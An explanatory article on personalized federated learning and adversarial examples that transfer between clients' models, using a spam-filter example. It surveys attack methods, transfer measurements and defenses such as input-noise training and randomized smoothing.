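# Defending personalized federated models against transferred adversarial examples: input noise, trace regularization and parameter sensitivity

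## Personalized federated learning and adversarial examples

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. A central server sends the clients a model, they train it on their own data, and the server combines what they send back. In personalized federated learning, each client ends up with its own model, fitted to its data, though the clients train part of it together.

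What the clients' models have in common also helps an attacker. A hostile client can find small changes to an input that make its own model err, then try the altered input on its peers' models. Fan and Chen (2026), in *Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning*, argue that the usual personalization methods are more vulnerable to this than centralized training is. As a defense, they propose changing training by adding random noise to the inputs, penalizing the trace of a matrix, and including a term that raises the model's sensitivity to its parameters.

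*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the threat with a spam filter. Suppose that forty mail providers train a filter together because none of them may share its customers' mail with the others, and that one of them makes its money from spam.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning and introduced its basic algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

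1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current weights wₜ.
2. Each chosen client k splits its nₖ training examples into small batches and takes gradient steps on its own loss, w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; batch), where η is the step size. It usually passes over its data several times.
3. The client returns the resulting weights uₖ. The examples themselves stay where they are.
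4. The server averages what it has received, wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) uₖ, where n is the number of examples that the averaged clients hold between them. A provider with ten times the mail counts ten times as much.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks generally fails to produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The averaged model was bad when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. FedAvg depends on this common starting point, so every participating client, including a hostile one, receives the same starting weights.

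### Why one model fits unlike clients poorly

FedAvg tries to minimize f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) Fₖ(w), where Fₖ is the average loss on client k's data. If examples were assigned to clients at random, each Fₖ would be a noisy estimate of f, and a model good for one client would be good for all. But real clients' data follow different distributions. For example, a university's users want conference announcements, while a consumer email provider's users report the same messages as junk. A single spam filter classifies a given message the same way for both groups, so it will be wrong for one of them however long it trains.

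*Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the error of a single shared model exactly in a linear setting. All clients compute the same few features from the input, but each weighs them by its own vector, called its head. The best single model uses the mean of all the heads. If one client's head is +1 and another's is −1, the mean is zero and the model predicts zero for both. The remaining error grows with the spread of the heads, and more data does not reduce it. With shared features and a separate head for each client, the error falls to zero.

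Clients' inputs can also look different even when their labels agree. *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hospitals that treat mostly the same cancers but whose scanners produce images with different intensity and contrast.

The benefit of personalization varies a good deal. Elhussein, Pollet and Gürsoy (2026) report in *PLayer-FL* that federated training on unlike data often leaves clients worse off than training alone. Kim and colleagues compared FedAvg, which trains a single shared model, with purely local training and a personalized method called FedEM, in which clients build several base models together and each mixes them in its own proportions. On a fake-news task, clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified inputs) was 0.61 for FedAvg, 0.79 for local training and 0.76 for FedEM, with wide variation between clients. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs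 in ten classes, it was 0.93 for FedAvg, 0.38 for local training and 0.76 for FedEM, so personalization lowered accuracy by 17 points compared with FedAvg.

### Two families of personalization

*Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) groups personalized methods by how much of the model the clients and server exchange, and *Bad-PFL* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same grouping.

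In full model-sharing every weight of a global model travels, and each client derives a private model from it. Fine-tuning is the simplest version: once federated training is over, a client trains the global model a little further on its own data and keeps the result. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, have each client carry two models at once. The client trains a copy of the global model w and sends back the change in that copy, as in FedAvg. Alongside it the client trains a personal model vₖ to minimize

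Fₖ(vₖ) + (λ/2)‖vₖ − w‖²

and vₖ never leaves the device. With λ = 0 the client is training alone, while a very large λ gives it the global model back. At the minimum the gradient of this expression is zero, which means that vₖ − w = −∇Fₖ(vₖ)/λ. The personal model therefore sits at a distance from w equal to the size of its own loss gradient divided by λ. The stronger the pull, the smaller the neighborhood of w in which everybody's private models lie, and every client knows w.

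pFedMe, the method of Dinh, Tran and Nguyen (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, uses the same penalty but feeds the personal models back into the global one. A client moves its copy of w some way towards its personal model and uploads the moved copy. In Ditto the global model would come out the same if nobody personalized at all. In pFedMe it carries an averaged trace of the private models.

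Partial model-sharing instead splits the network into shared and private parts. FedRep, by Collins and colleagues, divides it into a body that computes features and a small final classifier, the head. In each round, a client trains the head for many steps with the body frozen, then trains the body for some steps with the head frozen, and uploads only the body. FedBN keeps much less of the network private. Each client keeps only its batch-normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network according to their mean and spread in the data, and the server averages everything else. Li and colleagues motivate this choice with a toy problem in which two clients fit a cosine curve. The averaged weight did very well with a client's own normalization parameter, but badly when that parameter was averaged too.

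For an attacker, what counts is how much of a peer's finished model it already holds.

| Method | What a client knows of a peer's model | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The global weights from which the peer started | Where the peer's own training moved them |
| Ditto | The global weights that the penalty pulls towards | Every weight of the personal model |
| pFedMe | The same, with some influence of the personal models in them | Every weight of the personal model |
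| FedEM | All the base models | The proportions in which the peer mixes them |
| FedRep | The whole body, exactly | The head |
| FedBN | Everything outside the normalization layers, exactly | The normalization parameters |

The hostile provider knows every weight in a rival's filter approximately under Ditto, while under FedRep it knows nearly all of them exactly but nothing about the last few. It sees only the average of the uploads, not any one rival's, although in a federation of two it could subtract its own contribution and recover the other's.

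Newer methods use measurements to decide which weights are shared and which stay private. Elhussein and colleagues compute, after one pass of training, the layer at which sharing should stop. *Personalized Federated Learning with Residual Fisher Information for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) makes the choice for each individual weight and adapts it to each client. An attacker might then not know which of its own weights a peer also has.

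### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The altered input is x′ = x + δ, where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and ε is the perturbation budget. A value of ε is meaningful only for a given norm, and two norms are common. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input.

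L2 and L-infinity budgets permit quite different attacks. Kim and colleagues allowed an L2 budget of 4.5. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), so an attacker with that budget could change every number by about 0.08 or change only twenty of them by a full unit each. An L-infinity budget of 0.08 would allow only the first attack.

To find a good δ, attackers turn the machinery of training around. Training holds the inputs fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. The attack holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input x, whose correct label is y, for a model with weights θ. A small change δ raises the loss by roughly the inner product of g and δ. Under an L-infinity budget the largest rise comes from moving every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's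 sign. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values in g. Because this sum includes every feature, changes too small to notice can together raise the loss a lot. With a thousand input features, a gradient of size 0.1 on each and ε = 0.05, the estimated rise is 5, although no feature moves by more than 0.05. Under an L2 budget, the best single step is in the direction of g, and the loss rises by about ε times the L2 norm of g.

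That estimate treats the loss as a straight slope, which it is not, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss, takes many short steps and measures the gradient again after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π brings the input back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Under an L-infinity budget, Π clips each coordinate's change to the range [−ε, ε]; under an L2 budget, it shrinks the whole change to length ε. A single step from x with α = ε under an L-infinity budget is the same as FGSM. Kim and colleagues ran ten steps of size 0.01. With the sign step, ten steps change each coordinate by at most 0.1 and a CIFAR-10 image by at most 5.5 in L2 length, so the projection onto their budget of 4.5 can change the input only in the last two steps.

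This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. A spam filter has only two labels, so targeted and untargeted attacks on it are the same. The gradient changes the numbers that the filter computes from a message, not the words, so the spammer must still find wording that produces roughly those numbers and sells the product. An attacker can change an image's pixels directly, so results on images probably overstate somewhat how well the attack would work on mail.

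### What the hostile client knows

A white-box attacker has the victim's architecture and weights, and can run PGD directly on the victim's model. A black-box attacker has neither, but may train a substitute model and use it for a transfer attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts an adversarial example on one model, called the surrogate, and hopes that it also works on the victim. A grey-box attacker has some of the victim's weights, or a good approximation to them.

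Kim and colleagues apply the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box to federated learning. Under FedAvg, all clients have the same model, so a malicious client is a white-box attacker. If each client trains alone, a malicious client is a black-box attacker. If the models are personalized, it is a grey-box attacker. An outsider who never joined the federation is a black-box attacker in all three settings.

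Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, describe the malicious client as a black-box attacker because the victim's weights may differ from its own. They use FedProx, a variant of FedAvg in which a penalty like Ditto's keeps each client's local training close to the global model. But grey-box is a better term, because a FedProx client receives the global model at the start of every round it joins and so has much more information than an outsider.

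The attack is then simple for the hostile mail provider. It takes part in training like everyone else and ends with a working filter. It runs PGD on that filter until a spam message gets through, then mails the result to its rivals' customers. It crafts the message on its own machines after training, where neither the server nor the other providers can observe it, and Xiong and colleagues point out that the attacker may already have left the federation by then. Its own filter is the obvious surrogate, but under Ditto it also holds w, the point towards which the penalty pulls all the rival filters. The attack works only if a message that fools one provider's filter tends to fool the others, and *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* is among the works that find this kind of transfer to be a serious risk.

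Poisoning and backdoor attacks differ from transferred adversarial examples because they corrupt training. A poisoner supplies false labels or doctored updates to make the finished model worse. A backdoor attacker trains in a trigger, such as a small patch on an image, that produces a chosen label whenever it appears. (In a borderline case, *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), the poisoning happens while clients adapt their models at test time.) The hostile provider doesn't corrupt training, so a server that screens updates has no malicious ones to detect. It also needs no accomplices, whereas Xiong and colleagues note that work on poisoning often assumes an attacker with as many as 10 to 25 percent of the clients. Defenses against poisoning and backdoors don't necessarily work against transferred adversarial examples. Qin and colleagues found that FedRep held the success rate of backdoors below 10 percent,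 but that result concerns triggers planted during training. The word "robust" in Ditto's full title also refers to training-time attacks, specifically poisoned labels and malicious model updates.

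## Measuring whether adversarial examples transfer between clients

A researcher with access to every model in a test federation can measure how often adversarial examples transfer by treating each client as the attacker in turn.

### The attacker-by-victim table

1. Fix the attacker's knowledge and its budget. The knowledge determines the surrogate. Under Ditto, for example, a realistic attacker would use its personal model or the global weights w, whichever transfers better.
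2. Choose a set of test inputs and, for each client i, craft adversarial examples from them on i's surrogate.
3. Run these examples through the model of every other client j.
4. Enter the share that succeed in row i, column j of a table.

Success should leave out the mistakes that the victim would have made anyway. Suppose a filter's clean accuracy is 80 percent and its robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy on inputs modified by a stated attack at a stated budget, is 32 percent. The filter now errs on 68 percent of the messages, but it already erred on 20 percent. The attack turned 48 of every 80 correct answers into wrong ones, a success rate of 60 percent:

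success rate = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy

The formula assumes that every message the filter originally misclassified is still misclassified under attack. Occasionally the filter gets one right, so it is safer to compare the answers message by message.

This correction matters most when models differ in clean accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, Li, Gao and Wang (2024) attacked two federated image classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet200, a larger and harder dataset. Robust accuracy was similar, at 24 percent on CIFAR-10 and 23 percent on ImageNet200, although clean accuracy had been 90 and 55 percent. By the paper's measure, the attack transferred in 72 percent of cases on CIFAR-10 and 54 percent on ImageNet200.

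The transfer rate has a narrower denominator than the success rate. Its denominator includes only inputs that both models classified correctly and on which the attack then fooled the surrogate. If an attack fools the surrogate only half the time, a transfer rate of 80 percent may correspond to a success rate of little more than 40 percent. The two rates are nearly equal for undefended networks, because the attack almost never fails on the surrogate. When every client in a federation trains with a defense, the attacker's model has the defense too, so the rates can differ more and an evaluation should report both.

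The choice of test inputs also affects the measurement. Kim and colleagues started each attack from the attacker's own data, which is realistic for spam because the spammer writes the messages. But they measured the victim's clean accuracy on the victim's data. When clients' data differ, a spam filter may perform poorly on another client's messages even without an attack, so the ratio of the attack and clean figures gives only a rough success rate.

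Here is what a finished table might look like for four mail providers, with invented success rates in percent:

| Attacker | Victim A | Victim B | Victim C | Victim D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (100) | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 70 | (100) | 30 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 30 | (100) | 10 |
| D | 10 | 30 | 10 | (100) |
| Mean of the other three | 33 | 40 | 20 | 13 |

The bracketed diagonal shows each attack on the attacker's own model. These values help check that the attack is strong, since low values elsewhere would prove little if it were weak. The other twelve entries average 27 percent, but provider A loses 70 percent of its correct answers if B attacks. Averaged over attackers, though, B is the worst-hit client, at 40 percent. An evaluation should therefore report the overall mean and the worst-hit client, and state whether "worst" refers to a column's mean or to its largest entry.

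Individual clients can differ widely from the average. Kim and colleagues found that personalized models for a face-image task had a mean accuracy of 0.13 under attack from peers, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between clients. Because accuracy cannot fall below zero, a spread that large means that some clients scored well above the mean while many others fell close to zero.

### Gradient norm and cosine

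A short calculation shows which properties of the models produce a high entry in the table. Let g_A be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the input x, and g_V the gradient of the victim's loss at the same input. The attacker's best single step under an L2 budget, as before, follows its own gradient:

δ = ε · g_A / ‖g_A‖

The victim's loss changes by roughly the inner product of δ with the victim's gradient. Since the inner product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them,

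rise in the victim's loss ≈ δ · g_V = ε · ‖g_V‖ · cos(g_A, g_V)

The length of the attacker's gradient doesn't affect the estimate, because the attacker uses only its direction. If ε = 0.5, the victim's gradient has norm 2.0, and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.6, the estimated rise in the victim's loss is 0.5 × 2.0 × 0.6 = 0.6. For a white-box attacker, who uses the victim's own gradient, the cosine is 1 and the estimated rise is 1.0.

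| Change to the models | Gradient norm | Cosine | Estimated rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Halve the norm | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Halve the cosine | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Halve both | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

For example, suppose a spam filter gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. Its loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is about 0.11. The filter changes its answer when the probability drops below 0.5, where the loss is 0.69. A rise in loss of 0.6 is just enough to change the answer. After a rise of 0.3, the correct label still has a probability of 0.67, so the filter still catches the spam.

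A defense can lower either the victim's gradient norm, ‖g_V‖, or the cosine between the two clients' gradients. The norm depends only on the victim's model, so a client that trains differently to lower it becomes harder for every peer and outsider to attack, and its whole column in the table improves. Lowering the cosine requires the two models to respond to different features of the input, which sharing weights makes harder. Under FedAvg the cosine is exactly 1, so a defense can only lower the norm. In the invented table, A and B fool each other far more often than either fools the rest, which suggests a high cosine between them. The cosine is the same in both directions, so if B's examples work better on A than A's do on B, A probably has the larger gradient norm.

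Demontis and colleagues (2019) used input gradients to explain transfer between models, though not personalized ones. Building on their work, Li, Gao and Wang divide the increase in the target model's loss under a transfer attack by the increase under a white-box attack. To first order, the target's gradient norm and the perturbation budget cancel, leaving the cosine between the two models' input gradients.

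Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker uses only the signs of its own model's gradient. Changing a coordinate raises the victim's loss if the victim's gradient has the same sign there, and lowers it otherwise. If the signs agree on coordinates that account for 80 percent of the victim's total gradient magnitude, the loss rises by 80 − 20 = 60 percent of the increase a white-box attacker would cause.

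The estimate can overstate a defense's benefit because it uses the slope of the loss at the starting point, where a very confident model has a shallow slope. With the negative-logarithm loss, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct label. Raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the gradient norm by a factor of ten if the filter's underlying score stays equally sensitive to the input. The attacker then has to change the input somewhat more, but far less than ten times as much, because the slope steepens along the way. A smaller gradient norm is therefore a reason to expect less transfer, but only the table can confirm it.

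### Early measurements inside a federation

Kim and colleagues made what they believe were the first such measurements, which they presented in 2022 and 2023. They divided three data sets unevenly among 40 clients and trained each federation for 150 rounds with FedAvg, with FedEM and with purely local training. The data were CIFAR-10, the photographs of faces and a collection of true and fake news articles. Every client then attacked every other. For comparison, an outsider attacked with a separate FedAvg model trained from a different random start. The figures are mean accuracies:

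| Data | Training | Clean | Attack by a peer | Attack by the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Local | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Faces | FedAvg | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Faces | Local | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Faces | FedEM | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Fake news | FedAvg | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Fake news | Local | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
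| Fake news | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

On CIFAR-10, the rough success rate of a peer's attack was 100 percent under FedAvg, 83 percent under FedEM and 13 percent under local training. Personalization protected clients slightly better than a single shared model did, but much less than local training. Kim and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It is clearest on CIFAR-10, where the locally trained models were robust but misclassified 62 percent of ordinary images. On fake news there was almost no trade-off, because local training had the best clean accuracy of the three methods and about the same accuracy under a peer's attack as FedEM.

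The outsider in these tests had a strong surrogate, trained by federated learning on the same task. On CIFAR-10, its attacks on the FedAvg model were almost as effective as an insider's. An outsider with little data and a poor surrogate would presumably have done worse, so the advantage of being an insider was probably larger than the last two columns show.

Kim and colleagues also measured how closely the clients' input gradients aligned on CIFAR-10, on a scale where 0 means identical gradients and higher values mean worse alignment. The average was 0 for FedAvg, 0.78 for FedEM and 1.31 for local training. The distance between the clients' decision boundaries increased in the same order, while the success of the attacks decreased. For FedEM, the distance was 6.8 on ordinary inputs and 4.5 on adversarial ones. This hints that personalized models may resemble each other more on adversarial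 inputs, which would help an attacker, but the spread between clients was as large as the difference.

### A surrogate built from a few clients' data

Li, Gao and Wang considered attackers who take part in training but cannot see the model. They argue that commercial systems work this way. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, learns to predict words by federated training, but a user would have to break into the app or decrypt its traffic to extract the weights. Hostile clients certainly have their own data, which the federation trained on. They behave normally throughout training, then pool this data and train a surrogate model from scratch. In the terms used above, this is a black-box attack, even though insiders carry it out.

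One hundred clients each held an equal, random share of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet50, a common image network, by federated averaging. The attack was PGD with ten steps and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a surrogate trained on the data of one or two clients, the transfer rate was around 3 percent. When the attacker used the standard techniques of starting from a network already trained on other photographs and artificially varying its few images, the rate rose to 36 percent with one client's data, 48 percent with two clients' data and about 80 percent with seven. With AutoAttack, a stronger package of attacks, the rate passed 80 percent with the data of three clients, 3 percent of the total.

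Adversarial examples transferred better from surrogates trained on the federation's actual training data than from those trained on fresh data from the same distribution. Surrogates trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other classes, were ineffective. The transfer rate of a centrally trained surrogate rose to about 90 percent with 20 clients' data, then fell to 72 percent with all the data. A suspected cause was that centrally trained and federated networks differ in ways that extra data cannot remove. To test this, the surrogate was also trained by federated averaging, with the separate clients simulated on the attacker's side, and its transfer rate kept rising with more data, to 99 percent.

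Despite these results, Li, Gao and Wang conclude that federated learning is more robust than centralized training. They stopped both kinds of training at the same clean accuracy, 90 percent for ResNet50, and attacked each model from each kind of surrogate. These are the transfer rates in percent:

| Surrogate | Federated victim | Centralized victim |
|---|---|---|
| Federated | 99.8 | 97.7 |
| Centralized | 71.9 | 91.5 |

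The federated victim appears more robust than the centralized one when the surrogate is centralized, with a transfer rate of 72 percent compared with 91 percent. When the surrogate is federated, the federated victim does slightly worse than the centralized victim. The same reversal occurs with a smaller network on CIFAR-10 and with ResNet50 on ImageNet200. The advantage of federated training therefore depends on the attacker using a centralized surrogate, which attackers don't need to do in a federation whose clients receive the model.

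The paper also reports that federated models resist white-box attacks better at equal clean accuracy. The difference is meaningful on ImageNet200, where robust accuracy is 13.4 percent compared with 3.7 percent. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, it is 0.05 percent compared with 0.01 percent, so neither model has useful robustness.

In further tests, transfer from the centralized surrogate fell as the data became more scattered or more uneven between clients, and as the server averaged more clients in each round. A theorem in the same paper gives a lower bound on the expected cosine, and this bound is smaller for federated training than for centralized training. The experiments are the better evidence here, because a smaller bound does not prove that the cosine itself is smaller. The bound also rises as the server averages more clients per round, whereas transfer fell in the experiments.

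### Similar data and transfer

The theorem of Xiong and colleagues, published in August 2026, starts from the weights. They take an adversarial example x′ that works on the attacker's model and ask how much the two clients' losses on it can differ. If the loss changes by at most ι for each unit of distance between weights, then

|L_A(x′) − L_V(x′)| ≤ ι · ‖w_A − w_V‖

In FedProx, both clients begin a round with the same global weights, so the distance starts at zero. The authors then follow it through the local training steps. Let D be the difference between the clients' mixes of classes, the sum over all classes of |p_V(c) − p_A(c)|, where p(c) is the share of a client's data that belongs to class c. If half of one provider's mail is spam and a tenth of another's is, D = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. At each step the distance already there grows or shrinks by a factor b, and the difference in data adds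 at most η · G · D, where η is the step size and G the largest gradient of the attacker's model at that step. After m steps,

‖w_A − w_V‖ ≤ η · D · (G₍ₘ₋₁₎ + b·G₍ₘ₋₂₎ + … + bᵐ⁻¹·G₀)

Xiong and colleagues' theorem adds D and the sum, but their derivation multiplies them. The factor is b = 1 − ημ + ηγ, where μ is the strength of the FedProx penalty and γ limits how fast the gradient can change with the weights. A stronger penalty keeps the clients' models closer together, which tightens the bound and favors the attacker.

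If the two clients have nearly the same mix of classes, the victim's loss on x′ must be close to the attacker's, and the attack carries over. A large D only loosens the bound, so an attack may still transfer. The proof also assumes that images of the same class look the same at every client. Two hospitals that treat the same cancers with different scanners have D = 0, so their models would be identical under the theorem.

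Experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, fit the theorem moderately well. The gap in loss tended to grow with the difference in class mix, with rank correlations somewhat above 0.4 and 0.5 (1 means the rankings match exactly). Attacks succeeded less often when the clients' weights were further apart.

But the differences were far too small to protect anyone. Xiong and colleagues trained two kinds of network on both data sets, once with the data spread evenly and once unevenly, and attacked each undefended model in four ways. Clean accuracy ranged from 76 to 98 percent. Under attack it fell below 1 percent in every case, so the success rate was always above 98 percent. They write that attacks were slightly less effective on uneven data, but accuracies reported only as "below 1 percent" cannot show such a difference. A smaller attack budget might have revealed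 one. Their attacks were also more demanding than those in the earlier papers, running for 100 steps instead of ten, and most were variants of repeated FGSM designed to transfer well.

### Is personalized training more vulnerable than centralized training?

Fan and Chen conclude that adversarial examples do transfer between clients, because a malicious client can exploit what it knows from its own model. Their abstract reports a theoretical analysis and tests on several data sets, in which a range of personalized methods lost significant accuracy. This appears to contradict Li, Gao and Wang, who found federated models more robust than centralized ones. It also fits poorly with the results of Kim and colleagues, who found that personalization made attacks less effective in their tests.

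| Work | Surrogate | Victim | Compared with | Clients' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The attacker's own model | FedEM | FedAvg and local training | Uneven |
| Li, Gao and Wang | A new model trained for the attack | One federated model for all | A centralized model of equal clean accuracy | Even in the main tests |
| Xiong and colleagues | The attacker's own model | FedProx | The same system with defenses | Even and uneven |
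| Fan and Chen | The malicious client's own model | Several personalized methods | Centralized learning | Not given in the abstract |

Differences in the surrogates explain most of the conflict. Li, Gao and Wang held the surrogate fixed and changed the victim. That design is right for learning how federated training alters a model, but it is less useful for judging how exposed a client is, because joining a federation also changes what the attacker has. Data contributors need not receive any model in centralized training, whereas every client in personalized federated learning receives one related to its peers' models. A fair comparison of the two systems gives each attacker what it would actually have. The most likely explanation of Fan and Chen's result, reconstructed from the abstract, is that they made such a comparison and that the better surrogate outweighed any advantage in the victim's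 model.

By the same reasoning, Fan and Chen's answer would change if the centralized model were public. If a company trains a spam filter centrally and installs it on every customer's machine, any customer can mount a white-box attack on the others, with a cosine of 1. Personalized models would then be safer, as they were in Kim and colleagues' comparison with FedAvg, under which every client also had the victim's exact weights. The two results can both be right, because Fan and Chen's applies to centralized models that are kept secret and Kim and colleagues' applies to shared ones.

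How the data are split among clients matters in a similar way. Uneven data push clients' models apart and should lower the cosine. Li, Gao and Wang found a tendency in that direction, as did Xiong and colleagues. Models are personalized because clients' data are uneven, so tests on evenly spread data probably overstate transfer between personalized models. Judging by the results of Xiong and colleagues, though, uneven data may not reduce transfer much.

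The success rates in the four papers also aren't directly comparable. If all four scale pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack of Kim and colleagues could change each value by up to 0.1, about three times the limit of 8/255 for the other two attacks on CIFAR-10. An attack with a larger limit will succeed more often against any model.

The largest remaining gap is in measurements of the personalized methods themselves, which differ widely in how much of the model clients share. Kim and colleagues' table covers only one of them, FedEM. For FedRep, some evidence from backdoor attacks suggests that keeping the heads private gives little protection. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), one of four clients planted a backdoor in a FedRep federation that predicted engine failures. The trigger worked 63 percent of the time on the honest clients' models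 and 62 percent on the attacker's own, averaged over five runs that varied widely. The author attributes this to the poison being in the shared body, which feeds every head. Qin and colleagues had found FedRep much more resistant to backdoors, so the question is unsettled even for training-time attacks. An adversarial example that distorts the shared body's output would also reach every head, but how often the heads would then err together has to be measured on FedRep itself.

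## Adding random noise to the inputs

A client can make its model less sensitive to small changes by training on inputs that it has itself changed at random. Every time an example comes up in local training, the client draws a new noise vector ξ, adds it to the input and keeps the correct label:

w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; x + ξ, y), where ξ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Each coordinate of ξ is an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Over fifty passes through its data, the client trains on fifty different versions of every image. The server averages as before, and no other client has to add noise. A spam filter adds the noise to the numbers it computes from a message.

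### Training noise and prediction noise

Adding noise during training changes the weights. The finished model is an ordinary network that always gives the same answer for the same input and needs no extra computation to run. The client can instead leave the weights unchanged and add noise to each input at prediction, then either accept the answer for that one noisy copy or combine the answers for many copies.

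Accepting a single noisy answer is risky when the attacker can try again. Suppose a filter gives a message a 0.9 probability of being spam. Its score, the logarithm of the odds, is then ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, and the filter lets the message through if the score falls below zero. If the noise makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 1, that happens in 1.4 percent of draws. A spammer who sends the same message fifty times then has an even chance of getting at least one copy through, whereas the filter would catch every copy without noise. Combining many answers avoids this, because the combined answer hardly varies between attempts.

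Networks trained only on clean inputs tend to make mistakes on noisy ones, so defenders who add noise at prediction usually add it during training too. Adding noise only during training also helps, and it takes much less computation than adding noise at prediction.

Fan and Chen's abstract doesn't specify the distribution or strength of the "stochastic input noise" in their defense, or whether they also add it at prediction. They probably add it only during training, because the other two parts of the defense both act on training. If so, and if the noise is Gaussian, a standard calculation shows its effect on the model.

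### What training noise penalizes

Let L(x) be the loss at input x, g its gradient and H the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the input. For a small ξ,

L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + g · ξ + ½ ξᵀHξ

Now average over the noise. The middle term disappears because ξ has mean zero. In the last term, the product ξᵢξⱼ averages to zero when i and j differ, since the coordinates are independent, and to σ² when they are the same. Only the diagonal of H remains:

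average of L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) · tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Training on noisy inputs therefore amounts to training on clean ones with a penalty on how sharply the loss curves around them. Christopher Bishop derived this in 1995, in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. He also showed that for squared error, once the model fits well, the penalty reduces to the squared slope of the model's output.

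The spam filter shows how this penalty affects transferred attacks. If its score is a linear function of the input, with a gradient of length s, and p is the probability it assigns to the correct label, then the loss gradient has norm (1 − p)·s and the trace is p(1 − p)·s². With p = 0.9 and a loss gradient norm of 2.0, as in the earlier example of a transfer attack, s is 20 and the trace is 0.09 × 400 = 36. Noise with σ = 0.05 then adds 0.00125 × 36 = 0.045 to the average loss, raising it from 0.105 to 0.150. A direct calculation gives nearly the same figure.

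Halving s while keeping p the same cuts the penalty to a quarter. It also halves the loss gradient and therefore the estimated damage from a peer's attack, provided the cosine between the two models' gradients stays the same. The cosine may rise if every client trains with noise and all their models come to rely on the same coarse features. That would cancel part of the benefit, which is a reason to measure transfer with the whole federation using the defense.

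Training can also shrink the penalty by raising p. At p = 0.999 and s = 20, the trace is only 0.4, and noise with σ = 0.05 adds just 0.0005 to the loss. Once the filter is this confident, weak noise does almost nothing to reduce s.

The approximation breaks down when the noise is stronger. With σ = 0.25, the formula predicts an average loss of about 0.014 for the confident filter, but the true value is about 0.24. In one draw out of twelve, the noise pushes the message across the decision boundary, where the loss is large. The second derivative at the starting point does not reflect a boundary that far away.

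The formula has other limits:

- Many networks use units whose output bends abruptly at zero. Between the bends the score is linear, so its second derivatives there are zero, but noise crosses the bends and the loss changes accordingly. At a bend the average effect grows in proportion to σ, not σ².
- Software often clips noisy pixels back to the range from 0 to 1. A black pixel can then only become lighter, by 0.4σ on average, so the noise no longer has mean zero and the middle term doesn't disappear.
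- The trace adds up curvature in all directions, and a strongly negative value in one can hide a strongly positive value in another.

The result also holds on average, while each training step uses a single draw of the noise. In the example with p = 0.9, the term g · ξ has a standard deviation of 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.1, more than twice the penalty of 0.045. This random term averages out over a batch and over repeated passes, but it makes training less steady. Computing a trace penalty explicitly avoids it.

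### Voting over noisy copies

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter described randomized smoothing in their 2019 paper *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. To classify an input, the defender makes many copies of it, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on them and returns the most frequent answer. If the top class wins by enough, the method guarantees that no change to the input within a certain L2 distance can alter the result.

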